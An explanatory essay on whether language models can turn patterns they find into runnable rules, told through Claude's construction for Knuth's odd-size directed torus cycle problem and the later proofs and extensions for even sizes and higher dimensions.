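# Whether language models can turn the patterns they find into programs that run without AI

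## What it means to turn a pattern into a program

A large language model is an AI system that learns from text to write prose, mathematics and computer code. People now use these models on problems whose answers follow a pattern, such as a puzzle that comes in many sizes or a mathematical object to be built for every whole number. After working through a few small cases, the model may find the pattern and go on to give correct answers. If the pattern stays inside the model, each new answer requires another request. If the model or a person reading its output writes the pattern down as a formula or a short program, an ordinary computer can produce new answers without AI.

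The difference between having a program and having a list of answers matters for cost, and even more for trust. Someone who has only a model's answers for sizes 3 to 10 must pay for another call to get size 11, and hope that the model, which its maker may have replaced, gets it right again. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one call to a language model usually costs vastly more than testing a candidate answer with plain code. Anybody can check a ten-line program by running it on sizes its author never tried to look for one where it fails, or by reading it to try to work out why it always works.

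### Four kinds of answer

Answers to this sort of problem differ in strength. The weakest is an *instance*, a solution for one size or input, such as a list of steps for a 5 by 5 grid. The next is a *search program*, ordinary code that finds an answer by trying candidates. It needs no model, but it must search again for each new input, and the search can become impractical as inputs grow. A *rule* is stronger still. It is a formula or short program that gives the answer directly for every input in a stated range, with no search and no model. The strongest is a rule with a proof that it is right for every input in its range, including untested ones.

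Georgiev and colleagues encountered the difference between the middle two when using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs. In its "search mode", the programs search for one good object of a fixed size. In its "generalizer mode", the system has to write a program that solves the problem for any size n, which they found harder.

A small puzzle shows all four kinds. It uses an m by m grid of points (x, y), with x and y running from 0 to m − 1. Each step goes either right, which raises x by 1, or up, which raises y by 1. The grid wraps round, so a step right from the last column lands in the first, and a step up from the top row lands in the bottom one. The task is to find a closed route that visits every point exactly once. Mathematicians call such a route a *directed Hamiltonian cycle*, "directed" because the steps go one way only. *Claude's Cycles*,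 by the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026), describes a problem on the three-dimensional version of this grid. The language model Claude wrote down a two-dimensional pattern of this kind while working towards an answer to that problem.

For m = 3, here is an instance:

(0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (2,0) → (2,1) → (0,1) → (0,2) → (0,0)

These nine steps are all legal, and they visit nine different points and return to the start, which anyone can check by hand. The path does not help with m = 4.

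A search program would try right or up at each point and backtrack whenever it hit a point it had already visited. There are 512 ways to assign a direction to every point when m = 3, about 33 million when m = 5, and about 10^30 when m = 10. A decent program skips nearly all of these, but it still has to start the search over for each new size.

To get a rule, look at where the nine-step route turns right. It does so at (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1), the three points where x + y is a multiple of 3. That suggests: go right when x + y is divisible by m, otherwise go up. In code (the sign % gives the remainder after division):

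```
if (x + y) % m == 0: x = (x + 1) % m
else:                y = (y + 1) % m
```

When the answer to a problem is a mathematical object, an explicit recipe like this for building it is also known as a *construction*.

Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori*, proves that the rule works for every m of 2 or more. Let s be the remainder when you divide x + y by m. The points with the same s form a diagonal, with one point for each of the m values of x. Every step, right or up, raises s by 1, even if it wraps round, because wrapping changes x + y by exactly m. A route that starts on diagonal 0 therefore passes through diagonals 1 to m − 1 in order and returns to diagonal 0 after m steps. Only the first of those steps goes right, so x is then larger by 1.

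After m such rounds, x has taken all m values, so the route has visited every point of diagonal 0 and returned to its start. In a round that begins at x, the route crosses each of the other diagonals at x + 1, so over m rounds it also visits each of their points once. The m rounds of m steps therefore cover all m² points without repeats. The same argument works for any m.

The stated range is part of the rule, though. A grid 3 wide and 4 high has no closed route through every point. If a route goes right from some point, it can't go up from the point one place right and one place down, because both steps would land on the same spot. It must go right from there as well. Darijani, Miraftab and Morris (2022), in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles*, credit this observation to R. A. Rankin. On a 3 by 4 grid, repeatedly moving one right and one down passes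 through all 12 points, so if the route goes right from one point, it goes right from all of them. The route therefore always goes right or always goes up, and closes after 3 or 4 steps.

### Why a short rule is evidence, and why it falls short of proof

A table of directions for the m by m grid has m² entries, which is 9 for m = 3, 10,000 for m = 100 and a million for m = 1,000. The rule is two lines long for every m.

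Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* sets out a theory of inference that starts from that contrast. Its central idea is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data, so finding regularities is equivalent to compressing. In one of Grünwald's examples, a one-line program prints a string of 10,000 zeros and ones that repeats 0001, whereas the shortest program for a string of 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the string.

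The reason is that there are too few short descriptions for most strings to have one. At most a fraction 2^−k of all strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20. The list of rights and ups for the 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 bits, and a complete program that prints it fits easily into 2,000. That saving of 8,000 bits is too large to attribute to luck.

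But this argument has limits. You have to fix the description language before you look at the data; otherwise you could define "1" to mean your particular list and claim a spectacular compression. And Grünwald is firm that a preference for simple hypotheses is a strategy for learning from limited data, and involves no belief that simple hypotheses are likelier to be true. There is also a cheap way to fit everything. Through any n points with different x-values you can draw a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less, which typically predicts new points badly. A program with a separate line for each size somebody tested has the same defect. It is a table in disguise. (One might hope for a tool that always finds the shortest program for given data, but mathematicians have proved that no such tool can exist.)

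Even a short formula that fits every known case can be wrong. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of e^((n−1)/2) rounded up to a whole number. Starting from n = 0, this produces 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, which are the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The next value is 91, but the next Fibonacci number is 89. The formula grows by a factor of about 1.649 at each step and the Fibonacci numbers by about 1.618, and rounding hides the difference for the first ten terms.

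Even a pattern that holds for hundreds of millions of cases can fail, as Pólya's 1919 conjecture did. It concerns a running tally over the whole numbers that adds 1 for each number with an even count of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each number with an odd count. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Pólya conjectured that from n = 2 on the tally never rises above zero. Brent and van de Lune (2011) recount the conjecture's history in *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*. Pólya verified it up to 1,500, and Lehmer verified it up to 600,000 in 1956. In 1958 Haselgrove proved it false without producing a counterexample, though his proof pointed to one near 1.8 × 10^361. Lehman found an actual counterexample in 1960, and in 1980 Tanaka found the smallest, 906,150,257.

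In 1942, Ingham cast doubt on the conjecture by showing that it would imply an unlikely relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of primes. Lehmer's much longer check, fourteen years later, found no counterexample. Theoretical work had exposed a problem that testing on that scale could not detect. So when a machine-found rule passes every test up to some size, that is a good reason to look for a proof, and how far to trust the rule meanwhile depends a lot on whether anyone can explain why the pattern should continue.

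### To run, to check, to extend

"Without further AI help" can refer to running a result, checking it, or extending it. Running it means giving it m and getting a route. Checking it means confirming that it is correct, and extending it means adapting it to a new problem. A result may need AI for one of these and not for another.

The grid rule is trivial to run. Checking it can mean several things, and three tools come up again and again.

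An *evaluator* is code that scores or checks a candidate automatically. For the grid, it would be a dozen lines that follow the route, mark each point it visits, and report whether all m² points were visited. Evaluators make *program search* possible. In program search, a language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best go back to the model as material for the next round. An evaluator tests a candidate only on the problem sizes somebody runs, and it has to measure the right thing. If the grid evaluator just counted m² legal steps, it would pass a route that only circled the bottom row.

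A *certificate* is data that lets anyone confirm a result by a short calculation, however the result was found. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured red or green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. If the program answers "yes", it can output the colouring. If it answers "no", it can output a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which the colours cannot alternate. Either way, the user can check the answer without trusting the program or understanding how it works. The nine-step route above is a certificate only for m = 3.

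Covering every size at once takes a proof. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean so that a small trusted program can check every step, which removes the worry that a human referee missed a gap. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody meant. For example, a person who formalized the grid theorem and forgot to require that the points be different would get a valid proof of a worthless statement.

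Extending is harder to define, but the grid again gives an example. On a grid 3 wide and 6 high, a route that goes right when x + y is divisible by 3, and up otherwise, closes after 9 of the 18 points. The proof shows why this happens: each round of three steps contains one right and two ups, so after three rounds x has moved by 3 and y by 6, and both are back at their starting values. If the route instead goes up when x + y is divisible by 3, and right otherwise, each round raises y by only 1. It then takes six rounds, or 18 steps, for y to return to its starting value, so the route visits every point.

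The same reasoning gives an answer for every grid, which Darijani and colleagues attribute in this form to Trotter and Erdős. An m by n grid has a closed route exactly when the greatest common divisor of m and n is the sum of two positive whole numbers, a and b, where a shares no factor greater than 1 with m, and b shares none with n. For a 3 by 6 grid, the greatest common divisor is 3, and a = 2 and b = 1 meet the condition. A 3 by 4 grid has no closed route because the greatest common divisor is 1, which is not the sum of two positive whole numbers.

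Nobody would work this out from the list of nine steps, and the two lines of code are not much more help. The reason the rule works is the part that carries over to new grids. A result can therefore do well on the first two senses and badly on the third. For example, a long machine-written proof may pass every check in Lean but give its readers no idea what to try next.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

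There are several kinds of evidence on whether language models produce such results. Knuth's problem is a single case with an unusually full record, including the model's failed attempts. Such a case can show that a result is possible and how it came about, but it gives almost no evidence of how often this happens.

Program search has been tested more broadly. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. But they chose the problems themselves, and the method suits only problems for which someone can write an evaluator that gives a useful score.

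Controlled experiments come closest to measuring how often a model that answers correctly can also write down the rule, because the researchers plant the rule themselves. But planted rules tend to be small and artificial, and the models in a published experiment are soon out of date.

People also get simple results by pointing models at long lists of open problems. Some of these results are only instances, but a single instance can refute a conjecture, as the number 906,150,257 does for Pólya's conjecture. Such results can be very easy to check. But the public mostly hears about the successes, and nobody can calculate a success rate without also counting the failures.

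## How Claude solved Knuth's cycle problem for odd sizes

Donald Knuth came across the problem while drafting material on directed Hamiltonian cycles for *The Art of Computer Programming*, his multi-volume work on algorithms. It is set on the three-dimensional version of the wrap-around grid. Each point is a triple ijk of numbers from 0 to m − 1, so 012 means i = 0, j = 1 and k = 2. Three one-way arcs leave each point, one for each coordinate. Following an arc raises its coordinate by 1, or returns it to 0 if it was m − 1. Knuth calls this "bumping" the coordinate.

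The grid has m³ points and 3m³ arcs. The task is to divide all the arcs into three directed Hamiltonian cycles. Knuth wanted a method that does this for every m above 2.

Mathematicians had long known that one such route exists. Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, credits Curran and Witte with proving that every grid of this kind in three or more dimensions has a directed Hamiltonian cycle, and Keating with determining which two-dimensional grids split into two such cycles. Finding three routes that together use every arc is harder, because no two routes can share an arc. Aubert and Schneider proved in 1982 that it can't be done for m = 2. Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for every m from 4 to 16. These fourteen solutions made it very likely that larger grids have solutions too, but they didn't provide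 a way to construct one for m = 17.

In late February 2026, Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's exact wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. He also told it to write up every experiment in a file before starting the next one. That file let Knuth describe the failed attempts as well as the one that worked.

### The thirty-one explorations

Claude started by restating the problem. The three routes must leave each point by three different arcs, and there are six ways to assign the arcs to the routes, so a solution consists of one of these six assignments at every point. Any set of assignments uses every arc exactly once, so the only remaining requirement is that each route visit every point before it returns to one it has already visited.

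Claude first tried formulas that assigned the directions in rotation, with the amount of rotation given by a linear or simple quadratic expression in i, j and k, but none of them worked. It then tried brute force for m = 3, which was too slow because 27 points with six options each give 6^27 combinations, or about 10^21. In its third exploration, Claude turned to the flat grid and found a pattern of going right m − 1 times, then up once, repeated m times. (This is the two-line rule for the flat grid with right and up exchanged.) Claude then built a three-dimensional version, which Knuth recognized as a classical sequence called the modular m-ary Gray code. This gave one good route, but Claude could not find a way to split the remaining arcs into two more, and its next several approaches also failed.

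In exploration 15, Claude grouped the points into *layers*, and its final answer depends on this grouping. A layer is all the points with the same s, where s is the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Layers play the same role in this grid as diagonals do in the flat one. Every arc raises one coordinate by 1, so it leads to the next layer, or from the last layer back to layer 0.

Park's paper explains why this helps. A route returns to layer 0 exactly once every m steps, so you only need to track where it lands there. If it lands on all m² points of layer 0 before repeating any, it has visited all m³ points of the grid. For m = 101, that means tracking 10,201 landings instead of more than a million points.

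The new coordinates did not immediately produce a rule. Claude first tried making the choice depend on the layer alone, which failed. In exploration 18 it built the layers into a search program, which found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Exploration 20 used *simulated annealing*, a search method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. Larger annealing runs followed, and by exploration 24 Claude reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but it could not see how to generalize them. After exploration 25 it wrote in its file: "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

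This was correct, and a rather good statement of the difference between a search program and a rule, but it didn't immediately help. In exploration 27, Claude came close in a different way, taking its three-dimensional Gray code as the first route and rotating the roles of the coordinates to get the other two. Each of the three was a Hamiltonian cycle for every m from 3 to 9, but at 3(m − 1) points, all in the last layer, two of the routes used the same arc. For m = 9 that is 24 points out of 729. Although the fault was small, Claude proved in exploration 29 that a whole family of local repairs was impossible.

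In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that annealing had found ten explorations earlier and looked at what the choices in each layer depended on. The choices depended only on j in layer 0 and only on i in layers 1 and 2.

About an hour into the session, in exploration 31, Claude turned this into a Python program that gave valid answers for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

Somewhere between explorations 30 and 31, Claude turned the solution it had found by search into a general rule. A solution for m = 3 is in general a table of 27 choices, but nine are enough if each layer looks at a single coordinate. Unlike a position in the table, layers and coordinates have a meaning on a grid of any size. The coordinate values still had to be reinterpreted, because on the small grid they can only be 0, 1 or 2. When m is 11, for example, a 2 could stand for 2 itself or for the last value, m − 1. Claude's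 program uses the last value, and 1 stands for everything between the first value and the last. Knuth does not explain in his note how Claude settled on that reading, but tests on larger grids, which took almost no time to run, would very probably have exposed a wrong guess.

### The rule

Knuth tidied the Python program into a few lines of C. The choices in it come to this:

| Layer | Condition | Route 1 bumps | Route 2 bumps | Route 3 bumps |
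|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | any other i | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |

Each row contains i, j and k once, so no two routes ever take the same arc.

For example, when m = 3, route 1 can start at 022. The coordinates add up to 4, so s = 1, which is a middle layer. Since i is not 2, the route bumps j, which wraps round from 2 to 0, and moves to 002. Here s = 2, the last layer, and i = 0, so it bumps k and moves to 000. There s = 0 and j is not 2, so it bumps k again and moves to 001. It continues this way until it reaches 021, where s = 0 and j = 2, so it bumps i for the first time and moves to 121. After 27 steps it is back at 022.

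Running Claude's program requires no language model and little computing power. Stappers ran it for all fifty odd values of m from 3 to 101 and got three perfect routes each time. On the largest grid, each route has 1,030,301 points. He concluded that the odd case was solved. Knuth thought the conclusion reasonable but set about proving it, since fifty successes did not guarantee that the program would work for m = 103.

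### Why the rule works, and why m must be odd

Knuth's proof for route 1 starts from the table's rule that the route bumps i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. The route therefore spends one stretch at points with i = 0, then one at points with i = 1, and so on. If every stretch covers all m² points with its value of i, the route covers the whole grid.

Each stretch begins in layer 1, with j = m − 1, and ends in layer 0. The value of j each time the route reaches layer 0 shows what happens in between.

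Suppose first that i is neither 0 nor m − 1. On each trip round the layers, the route bumps k once, on leaving layer 0, and bumps j at the other m − 1 steps. Because j cycles through m values, raising it by m − 1 is the same as lowering it by 1. So at layer 0, j takes each of its m values once, in the order m − 2, m − 3, …, 0, m − 1. When j reaches m − 1 there, the route bumps i and the stretch ends.

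When i = m − 1, the route bumps k at every step of the trip except the last, where it bumps j. Each trip therefore raises j by 1, so j again takes every value from 0 to m − 1.

The route depends on m being odd in the stretch with i = 0. Here it raises k by 1 in layer 0, j by 1 in each of the m − 2 middle layers, and k by 1 again in the last layer. Raising j by m − 2 is the same as lowering it by 2, modulo m. For m = 5, the values of j at layer 0 are 2, 0, 3, 1 and 4, which covers all five. This works for any odd m, because steps of 2 around a circle with an odd number of places reach every place before repeating, whereas with an even number they reach only half.

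The route therefore makes m trips round the layers in each stretch. The trips use the same moves in the same order but start from different values of j, so no two visit the same point. Each trip has m steps, so each stretch covers m² different points, and the whole route covers m³.

The rule fails for m = 4. Route 1 covers only eight of the sixteen points with i = 0, and closes after 56 steps instead of 64. The other eight points form a separate loop. Park proves that solutions exist for every m of 3 or more, both even and odd, so the failure is specific to this rule.

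Knuth's appendix treats routes 2 and 3 similarly, and in both a coordinate again moves in steps of 2. In the 6 March version, one of the conditions there has m + 1 where it should have m − 1, a misprint Knuth corrected ten days later. The misprint doesn't affect the C program, which anyone can run, but it shows why a second check on a written proof is welcome. Kim Morrison, who works on the proof language Lean, had already posted a formal version of Knuth's proof on 4 March, four days after the date on the original note. Knuth was glad of it, "because I've been getting more errorprone lately."

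Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection includes a Lean statement of the theorem from Knuth's note. It defines a directed Hamiltonian cycle as a rearrangement of the points that follows the arcs, moves every point and forms a single cycle. The theorem requires three such cycles, with every arc belonging to exactly one of them. A reader who knows the problem can check in a few minutes whether this matches Knuth's wording.

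### How much of it was luck?

After the proof was done, Knuth asked how special Claude's rule was, so he looked at all the rules of the same general type. In these rules, which he calls "Claude-like", the choice at a point can depend only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m − 1 or something in between.

On the 3 by 3 by 3 grid those three possibilities are the values 0, 2 and 1, so every point has its own combination. You can therefore read *any* solution for m = 3 as a rule for larger grids. At each point of a larger grid, the rule replaces each of i, j and s by 0 if it is 0, by 2 if it is m − 1, and by 1 otherwise, then copies the direction taken at the small-grid point with those values. For example, the point 301 on the grid with m = 5 has i = 3, j = 0 and s = 4, which become 1, 0 and 2. The small-grid point with those values is 101. Claude's first route bumps j at 101, so the rule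 bumps j at 301 too, and goes to 311.

The recipe always gives a rule, but the rule may be wrong. Knuth tried it on the Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 that comes first in dictionary order. At m = 5, the resulting route closes after 75 points instead of visiting all 125.

He then counted the directed Hamiltonian cycles in the small grid and found exactly 11,502. Of these, 1,012 still work when the recipe extends them to m = 5, and 996 work for both m = 5 and m = 7. Those 996 work for every odd m. A solution needs three cycles that together use every arc exactly once, and for m = 3 there are 4,554 ways to choose them. In 760 of those, about one in six, all three cycles come from the 996, so exactly 760 Claude-like rules are correct for every odd m.

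Sixteen cycles pass at m = 5 and fail at m = 7, so a single successful test at m = 5 could have misled someone. But no cycle passes at both sizes and fails at a larger odd m. Claude had tested its program at 5 and 7, which was enough to show that it worked for every odd m, although nobody could have known this until Knuth's census showed which failures were possible. Given that result, the fifty sizes Stappers tried added no further evidence.

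The second concerns luck, since one in six is very good odds. In exploration 18, Claude's search program had found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Someone who knew Knuth's recipe could have extended that solution mechanically, without any insight into it, tested it at 5 and 7, and tried another if it failed. If the search finds the 4,554 solutions about equally often, which nobody has checked, half a dozen attempts would usually be about enough.

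Once Claude had found the layers and treated first and last values as special, extending a solution was easy, so finding one that extends took little luck. Knuth similarly writes that Claude found one of the hundreds of solutions "by deducing where to look." It seems right to call that insight, in the modest sense that a good choice of coordinates made a hard problem fairly easy. Claude took fifteen explorations to reach the layers and another sixteen to get from there to the program, with many detours. In exploration 30, it observed that each layer depends on one coordinate, which made the pattern visible and the program short. The census suggests that the program didn't need this property to be correct, since Knuth's definition of a Claude-like rule doesn't require it.

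Knuth wondered whether Claude's rule was the nicest of the 760, looked at several others, and found none he liked better. Then a correspondent who goes by the name "Exocija" sent him one that he called "probably the simplest possible, from the standpoint of computation":

| Layer | Condition | Route 1 bumps | Route 2 bumps | Route 3 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | any other j | i | k | j |
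| 0 < s < m − 1 | none | i | j | k |
| s = m − 1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | any other j | j | k | i |

This rule doesn't depend on i. In all the middle layers (99 of the 101 layers when m = 101), route 1 bumps i, route 2 bumps j and route 3 bumps k. The rule was number 369 on Knuth's list of 760. He remarked that he would have found it himself if he had gone through the whole list carefully.

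Exocija's write-up, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, proves the rule by following the landings in layer 0. On route 1, j rises by 1 at each landing, while i + j stays the same until j wraps round to 0, when i + j drops by 1. So j takes all m values for each value of i + j, and the landings cover all m² combinations. The same argument works for route 3 with i − j in place of i + j. Both arguments hold whether m is odd or even. Route 2 needs m to be odd, because j falls by 2 at each landing and i rises by 2 over every m landings, and steps of 2 miss half the values when m is even. The simpler rule is therefore more informative about the unsolved sizes than Claude's was, because only one route causes the difficulty. Exocija told Knuth that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

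Park, working independently in the same weeks, found a rule of about the same size. It treats layers 0 and 1 as special and checks only whether k = 0. Shifting one coordinate by 1 and renaming the axes also turns it into a Claude-like rule, so it must be among the 760.

### What the people contributed

Claude found the construction and tested it on five sizes, and Knuth wrote the proof. Knuth had been stuck on finding a construction for several weeks, and he says that he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI. But the tests didn't prove that the construction works for every odd size. To prove that, Knuth had to see why *i* changes so rarely. Rosendahl (2026), in *From the president*, a column in the journal of the TeX Users Group, writes that a language model "was able to prove a conjecture" of Knuth's, which credits Claude with Knuth's part of the work.

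Knuth and Stappers had also done a lot before Claude started. Knuth had posed the question precisely, and Stappers's instances up to m = 16 were good evidence that a general solution existed. During the session, Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on random errors, and some of the earlier search results were lost each time. He also had to remind it to keep its log after every two or three test programs. None of these contributions supplied a mathematical idea, but the session might not have succeeded without them. The observation in exploration 30 depended on a result from exploration 20, which Claude might not have had if it had kept no record.

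One run can't show whether the logging instruction helped, or how much. You would have to give the same model the same problem many times, with and without the instruction, and count how often it found a rule. We also can't tell from Knuth's note how many other people gave Claude a problem that week and got nothing. Few sessions are written up as carefully as this one. Rosendahl was struck less by the model's success than by Knuth's effort in writing and revising six pages about it.

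The problem also suited the method unusually well. Small grids were quick to search, a program could check any candidate in moments by following the routes and counting points, and, as the census later showed, correct rules of a simple type were plentiful. Without any one of these advantages, the same model and person could easily have a different result. Something similar happened almost immediately, when Stappers asked Claude to go on to even m. Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly, so he stopped the search.

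## How the even sizes were solved, and then every dimension

As with odd m, Claude had found solutions for small even sizes (m = 4, 6 and 8) by search, but this time it couldn't turn them into a rule. On 2 March 2026, after a first attempt had broken down, Stappers had Claude Opus 4.6 work on the even sizes again for about four hours. He told Knuth that it had made some progress but hadn't fully solved the problem.

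The program from that session builds part of an answer from the layers, much as in the odd case, and then searches for changes that repair the rest. Claude used simulated annealing and backtracking for the search, and spent most of the last part of the session speeding it up. Stappers then suggested CP-SAT, a solver in Google's open-source OR-Tools that can require a set of arcs to form a single closed route. After that, solutions came within seconds.

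Anyone can run this program without a language model and check its output by following three routes. But it is a search program, not a rule, so the only way to learn whether it succeeds at m = 50 is to run it at m = 50. It also gives mathematicians nothing to prove, because a proof for every even m has to start from a statement of which coordinate each route bumps at each point, and here nobody knows that until the search for that m has finished. A faster search would have the same defect. Claude may have kept working on the search's speed because it could measure it on every run. In the odd case, progress had come from looking closely at a solution Claude already had.

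### A rule for even sizes from 8 upwards

On 4 March, Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex had generated code that produces the three routes for even m of 8 or more. He had tested it at all 97 even sizes from 8 to 200 and at random even sizes between 400 and 2,000, where the grid has up to 8 billion points. But he thought it looked "far more chaotic" to prove correct by hand than Claude's rule, because the pattern was much more complex.

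Most of the rule is simple. In the first m − 2 layers, route 1 always bumps i, route 2 always bumps j and route 3 always bumps k. The only test in the last layer is whether i is m/2 − 1 or m/2. Nearly all the complication is in layer m − 2, where the table of choices has 39 lines, compared with six for Claude's entire rule for odd m. The table treats i = 0, i = 1 and the four values from m/2 − 2 to m/2 + 1 separately, and some lines depend on whether m is divisible by 4.

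A rule like this is hard to infer from small sizes. When m = 6, m/2 − 2 equals 1, so two cases that the table treats differently fall on the same points. The full pattern can first appear at m = 8, the largest even size for which Claude had reported a solution in its first session.

Ho's tests couldn't rule out a failure at some larger size. Knuth had used a census to show that testing two sizes was enough to confirm Claude's rule for odd sizes, but Ho had no similar result.

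### The fourteen-page proof

Ho gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released. He pointed the model to Knuth's note and asked for a rigorous proof, some insight into why the rule works, and any simpler construction. The result, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* (2026), names GPT-5.4 Pro as its only author. Ho said he hadn't needed to edit it, and Knuth called it "apparently flawless".

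Like Knuth's proof for odd m, this proof follows a route's landings in layer 0. If m were 8 and the last two layers had no special cases, route 1 would bump i seven times and j once on each trip round the layers. It would return to layer 0 with k unchanged and j raised by 1, so after eight trips, or 64 steps, it would be back at its starting point. The grid has 512 points, so each route would consist of eight separate loops. The eight landings on one loop are called a row.

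The special cases cut these loops open and join them together. Route 2 is the clearest example. Each of its rows has a fixed i, and its landings in row 0 run from k = 0 to k = 7. After the last one, a special case in layer 6 bumps i, so the route enters row 1 instead of returning to the start of row 0. It passes through all the rows in turn this way. The order is less regular near the middle, where the landings in row 2 are at k = 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3 and 5, but the route still makes each landing once. There are eight rows of eight landings, with eight steps per landing, so the route covers all 512 points.

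Routes 1 and 3 are harder because each leaves row 0 at three different places and so makes three excursions through the other rows. The proof shows that the three excursions never share a landing and that together they cover every row. It must also establish where each excursion returns to row 0, since the wrong arrangement would close the route too early. The arrangement depends on whether m is divisible by 4, but in both cases the route closes only after visiting everything.

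The paper gives the insight Ho asked for but no simpler construction. Much of it consists of reading paths off the 39-line table, and at several steps readers have to do the substitution themselves. A patient reader can check all of it and compare each claim about a row with what the program does at m = 8 or 10.

### A simpler rule from two models

Keston Aquino-Michaels soon found another rule for odd m and one for even m that Knuth, in his revised note of 6 March, calls "elegant" and considerably simpler than Ho's. Aquino-Michaels used GPT and Claude together, as two agents that shared data. During this work he also found the paper by Darijani and colleagues on routes that share no arcs, which Knuth had missed.

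Aquino-Michaels's 20-page account, *Completing Claude's Cycles* (2026), analyses how the two models worked together. Knuth liked this part best and thought it might matter for how people approach other problems. He describes the models' skills as complementary but doesn't say what each contributed. One success can't show that two models do better together than one alone, and Ho got his rule and proof by using one model after another.

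### Why even sizes are harder

The March paper by SangHyun Park of Yonsei University, which covers odd and even m alike, also explains what is different about even sizes.

Park uses *return maps*, which take each point where a route lands in layer 0 to the next such point. On the flat grid, the two-line rule raises x by 1 between consecutive landings on diagonal 0, so its return map is x → x + 1. A second route that always makes the opposite choice goes right m − 1 times per round, so its return map is x → x − 1. Each map runs through all m values of x, and the two routes together use every arc of the flat grid.

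In three dimensions, a landing has two free coordinates. After a change of coordinates, Park's return maps for odd m all behave like an odometer with two dials. One dial advances at every landing, and the other advances only when the first completes a turn. Such a map visits all m² landings. For even m, the same rule still gives two perfect routes, but the third has a dial that moves in steps of 2, and that route splits into m + 2 loops.

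Park proves that one natural kind of adjustment can never make the odd-size rule work for even m. He gets his odd-size rule by starting from the simplest arrangement, in which route 1 always bumps i, route 2 always bumps j and route 3 always bumps k. Each route then consists of m² separate loops of m steps. He changes this arrangement through exchanges, in which two routes trade arcs at a set of points chosen so that each route still enters and leaves every point exactly once. Five exchanges are enough for odd m.

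An exchange can change the total number of loops, but not whether that total is even or odd. (Park states this equivalently in terms of the signs of permutations.) The plain arrangement has 3m² loops and a solution has 3. For odd m, both numbers are odd. For even m, 3m² is even, so no sequence of exchanges can turn the plain arrangement into a solution.

Park therefore built a separate rule for even m, which differs from the plain arrangement only in layers 0, 1 and 2. Layers 1 and 2 need one yes-or-no test each, and layer 0 has special cases along a few lines of points. This pattern works when m leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 6. When the remainder is 4, one route stays split into three strands until he adds another line of special points. The first size that needs this extra line is 10, because m = 4 is too small for the rule and has its own table. Someone with Claude's three instances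 could have found the simpler pattern, confirmed it at 6 and 8, and then seen it fail at 10.

Park also formalized the construction in Lean. At the end of August, Google (2026) listed "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among seven open problems that teams of agents running on its Gemini 3.7 Flash model had solved, with a proof verified in Lean. If the name refers to the three-dimensional problem, the agents found a new proof of a result several people had reached in March.

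### From three dimensions to every dimension

A grid with d coordinates has d arcs leaving each point, so a solution needs d routes. Park went on to higher dimensions, at first only for odd m, and each dimension required a new idea.

Park explains in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* (2026) that a small correction to an odometer was no longer enough in five dimensions. The choices in one layer depend on which of five shifted coordinates are zero. Only 27 combinations can occur, and a finite comparison shows that no route enters the same point twice from that layer. For m = 3, Park lists 81 landings that anyone can follow as a certificate for that size.

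*Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026) gives a uniform construction in seven dimensions for odd m of 7 or more. Park proves that the method can't work for m = 3 or m = 5, and covers those two sizes with finite tables that Lean checks. Another of his constructions combines solutions in dimensions a and b into one in dimension a × b, so he concentrated on prime dimensions. Because there are infinitely many primes, solving them one at a time could not cover every dimension.

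In May he proved the odd case in every dimension. In June his *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (2026) introduced *coordinate splitting*, which starts with one dimension and adds the others one at a time.

In a small example, three points numbered 0, 1 and 2 form a ring, with two parallel arcs from each point to the next. Routes A and B each go round the ring on their own arcs. Every point also has a second coordinate, t, which runs from 0 to 2 and wraps round. At each point of the ring, one of the two routes has to raise t by 1 as it leaves. A does this at point 0, and B does it at points 1 and 2. A trip round the ring therefore raises t by 1 for A and by 2 for B. Neither number shares a factor with 3, so each route needs three trips before t returns to its starting value, and by then it has visited all nine combinations of point and t.

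These are two routes on the 3 by 3 grid, with y equal to t and x equal to the ring position minus t. A step that raises t goes up, every other step goes right, and the ring position is x + y. Route B goes right when x + y is divisible by 3 and up otherwise, which is the two-line rule again.

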